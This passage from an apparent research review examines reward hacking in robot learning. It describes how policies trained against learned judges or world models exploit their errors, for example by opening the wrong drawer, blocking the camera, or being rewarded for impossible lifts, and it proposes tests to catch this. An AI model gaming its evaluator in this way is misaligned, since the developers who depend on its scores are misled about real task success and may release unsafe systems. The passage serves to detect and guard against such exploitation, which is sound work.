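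Luo and colleagues found a fix that works in simulation and needs no labels. After each attempt, a program returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position and renders the images again, and Robometer scores the new images. A policy then gets no reward for opening the wrong drawer. With this reward, correct openings rose by 14.1 points and wrong ones by 1.9, about the same as when the reward was based on the true result. The fix would also work for the two pots in a simulator, but not on a real robot, because no program can put the empty pot back and retake the picture there.

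### Four uses of a score

Wan and colleagues distinguish four uses of a judge's score. The judge needs to be more accurate when an optimizer can exploit its errors.

| Use | Where the behaviour comes from | What the judge needs | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting training data | a fixed set of recordings | good average accuracy, with false positives counted separately | the policy learns from a failure |
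| Ranking policies | policies made without using the score | good average accuracy and calibration | the developer releases the wrong policy |
| Reward | a policy that training pushes towards higher scores | no errors that training can find and exploit | the policy satisfies the judge without doing the task |
| Allowing or blocking actions | a running policy | no exploitable errors, and an answer within milliseconds | damaged hardware |

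A judge can therefore be good enough to select demonstrations but unsafe as a reward. Training needs thousands of judgments, which pushes developers towards judges that take few resources to run. Wan and colleagues find that the kinds that take the fewest resources are also the least well validated. These are learned models and signals from inside the policy, such as its uncertainty.

The survey also notes that robotics has no shared test of exploitability, meaning how easily a search can find behaviour that a judge wrongly accepts. Developers of reward models test for reward hacking on their own tasks and policies, so their results are hard to compare. The survey's literature search ended in early July 2026, before *CriticHack* appeared in October. *CriticHack* compares several judges under the same training, but it covers only two tasks and one kind of mistake.

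### Why a calibration guarantee lapses

Developers can set a judge's threshold to give a statistical guarantee on how often failed attempts pass. For example, they might collect 200 failed attempts and set the threshold so that only 5% score above it. If future failures come from the same source, about 5% of those will pass too. This method is a form of conformal prediction, and it requires exchangeability, meaning that the old and new attempts could be shuffled together without changing their statistics.

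Training breaks this condition because the new failures come from a different policy, and training has favoured the kinds of failure that score highly. The guarantee can therefore stop holding even though the judge hasn't changed.

In Luo and colleagues' figures, opening the wrong drawer made up 17% of the policy's failures before training with Robometer and 34% afterwards. The average scores given above imply that failures averaged about 0.25 before training. If each type of failure kept its average score, the new mix would average about 0.33.

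Stated probabilities become inaccurate in the same way. Suppose a judge gives a score of 0.9 to 100 attempts by the original policy. Of these, 90 are real successes, and in the other 10 the robot blocks the camera. If training makes this trick nine times as common and leaves the number of real successes unchanged, only half the attempts with a score of 0.9 will be real successes.

Developers can recalibrate with new labelled attempts, but the correction applies only to the policy that produced those attempts and may fail after the next round of training. Some methods recalibrate continuously, but their guarantees hold only in the long run, according to Wan and colleagues, and a policy may do a lot of damage before then.

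### Exploiting errors in a world model

A policy trained on a real robot can exploit the judge's errors, but it can't lift a 9.5 kg pot with a Franka arm. A world model that generates false successes can produce a video of the arm lifting the pot, and the policy is then rewarded for an impossible action even if the judge assesses the video correctly.

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, calls this problem "model exploitation" and describes it as the characteristic failure of training a policy inside a learned model. *HaWMPO* (2026) presents a method for training VLAs this way and warns that invented events can lead a policy to exploit the learned model's biases instead of learning actions that work. It adds a separate model to detect invented events during training.

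Several studies since the summer have measured how much error a policy could exploit in the judgment. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful demonstrations, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object too early. They ran each altered version in a simulator to check whether it failed, then had world models predict its value on a scale from 0 to 1.

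One model, fine-tuned only on the standard data for its benchmark, gave 80% of 484 verified failures a value above 0.5. It distinguished successes from failures no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.495. After the researchers also trained it on altered demonstrations with known results, it gave 30% of the failures a value above 0.5, and its AUROC rose to 0.743. Three repeats of this training were less successful, and the average share of failures valued above 0.5 across all four runs was 38%.

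The improvement also raised the share of successful attempts that the model gave low values, from 31% to 38%. On another set of tasks, both versions overvalued only 2.5% of the failures, but they also gave low values to about 99% of the successes, so the low false positive rate doesn't show that they could distinguish failures from successes.

The choice of failures also mattered. Xu and colleagues compared training on altered demonstrations with training on an equal number of failures from a policy's own attempts. The altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the average values of successful and failing actions, compared with 0.014 for the policy's own failures. An altered demonstration starts from the same scene as a successful one, so the model can learn which change in the action made it fail. This supports using matched scenes, although these pairs differ in the action rather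 than in a physical property such as weight.

World models also flatter weak policies most. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared success rates in generated videos with the true rates in a conventional simulator, for four VLAs on three two-armed tasks. For the existing world models it tested, the relation was roughly

$$\text{predicted rate} = 0.919 \times \text{true rate} + 0.087$$

A policy that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed about 91% of the time. The excess came from failed grasps that the models showed as successful. The paper's own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

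*WorldFailBench* (2026) tested whether seven world models reproduce how policies fail, at what stage they fail, and under what conditions success turns into failure. It found substantial gaps. A feasibility reward depends most on the world model reproducing those conditions correctly, because they determine whether a 3.5 kg pot stays on the stove in the generated video.

These three studies show that world models have errors a policy could exploit, but not how quickly a policy would find them. The judge also makes errors, and in *GE-Sim 2.0* it was eight points less accurate on generated videos than on recorded ones.

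### A test for a feasibility reward

Wan and colleagues propose nine measures for judges, including three for judges that a policy trains against. Those three would be a reasonable test of a feasibility reward if applied to the stockpot.

To search for false positives, the developer can train a disposable policy against the judge, or collect thousands of varied attempts, and have people check the ones with the highest scores. If 40 of the top 50 are failures, the judge is unsuitable as a reward, even if it accepts only 10% of failures on average. Luo and colleagues' check of the untrained policy is an easy first step, but it can find only mistakes this policy already makes.

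To measure how training changes the judge's error rate, people label attempts from the policy before and after training, using the same rules. If the judge accepts 10% of the failures before training and 35% afterwards, training has made the judge's errors much more common. A well-trained policy fails less often, so the developer may need to record more attempts after training to get enough failures. With 200 failures, a rate of 10% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

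**Gain under other judges.** A panel of judges that took no part in the training scores the same two checkpoints. The share of the gain that the panel confirms is

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{training}}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average score at the last checkpoint minus the average at the first. If the training judge's average rises from 0.30 to 0.80 and the panel's from 0.28 to 0.38, then $R = 0.10/0.50 = 0.2$, so the panel confirms a fifth of the gain. If the panel's average falls to 0.23 instead, $R$ is −0.1, and the policy has probably become worse while its reward rose. The ratio means little when the training judge's gain is close to zero, so both gains should be reported with it.

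*CriticHack* shows how $R$ can mislead. Training with Robometer raised Robometer's average score by 0.137 and the true success rate by 0.102. If the simulator's true result is used in place of a panel, $R$ is about 0.74. That looks good, but the robot opened the wrong drawer in 25% of attempts, up from 14%. The developer has to count each type of failure separately to detect this increase.

The panel could also miss the same failures as the training judge. RoboReward gave wrong-drawer failures and successes the same average score, 0.95, so it would have been a poor check on Robometer. A panel for the stockpot should include something other than VLMs, such as a scale under the shelf or a force sensor in the robot's wrist. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses similar measures for language models that take images as input, including the gap between the reward and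 a reliable reference score.

A feasibility reward also allows a test that needs no human labels. The developer can include tasks the robot cannot do, such as lifting the 9.5 kg pot with the Franka arm in one go. Any attempt the judge accepts is then a false positive. If acceptance on these tasks rises from 2% to 30% during training, the policy is exploiting the judge or the world model. Each impossible task should be paired with a feasible one, such as lifting the same pot empty, because a judge that rejected every pot would otherwise pass the test. Most of these attempts can run in a simulator that models weight and torque limits.
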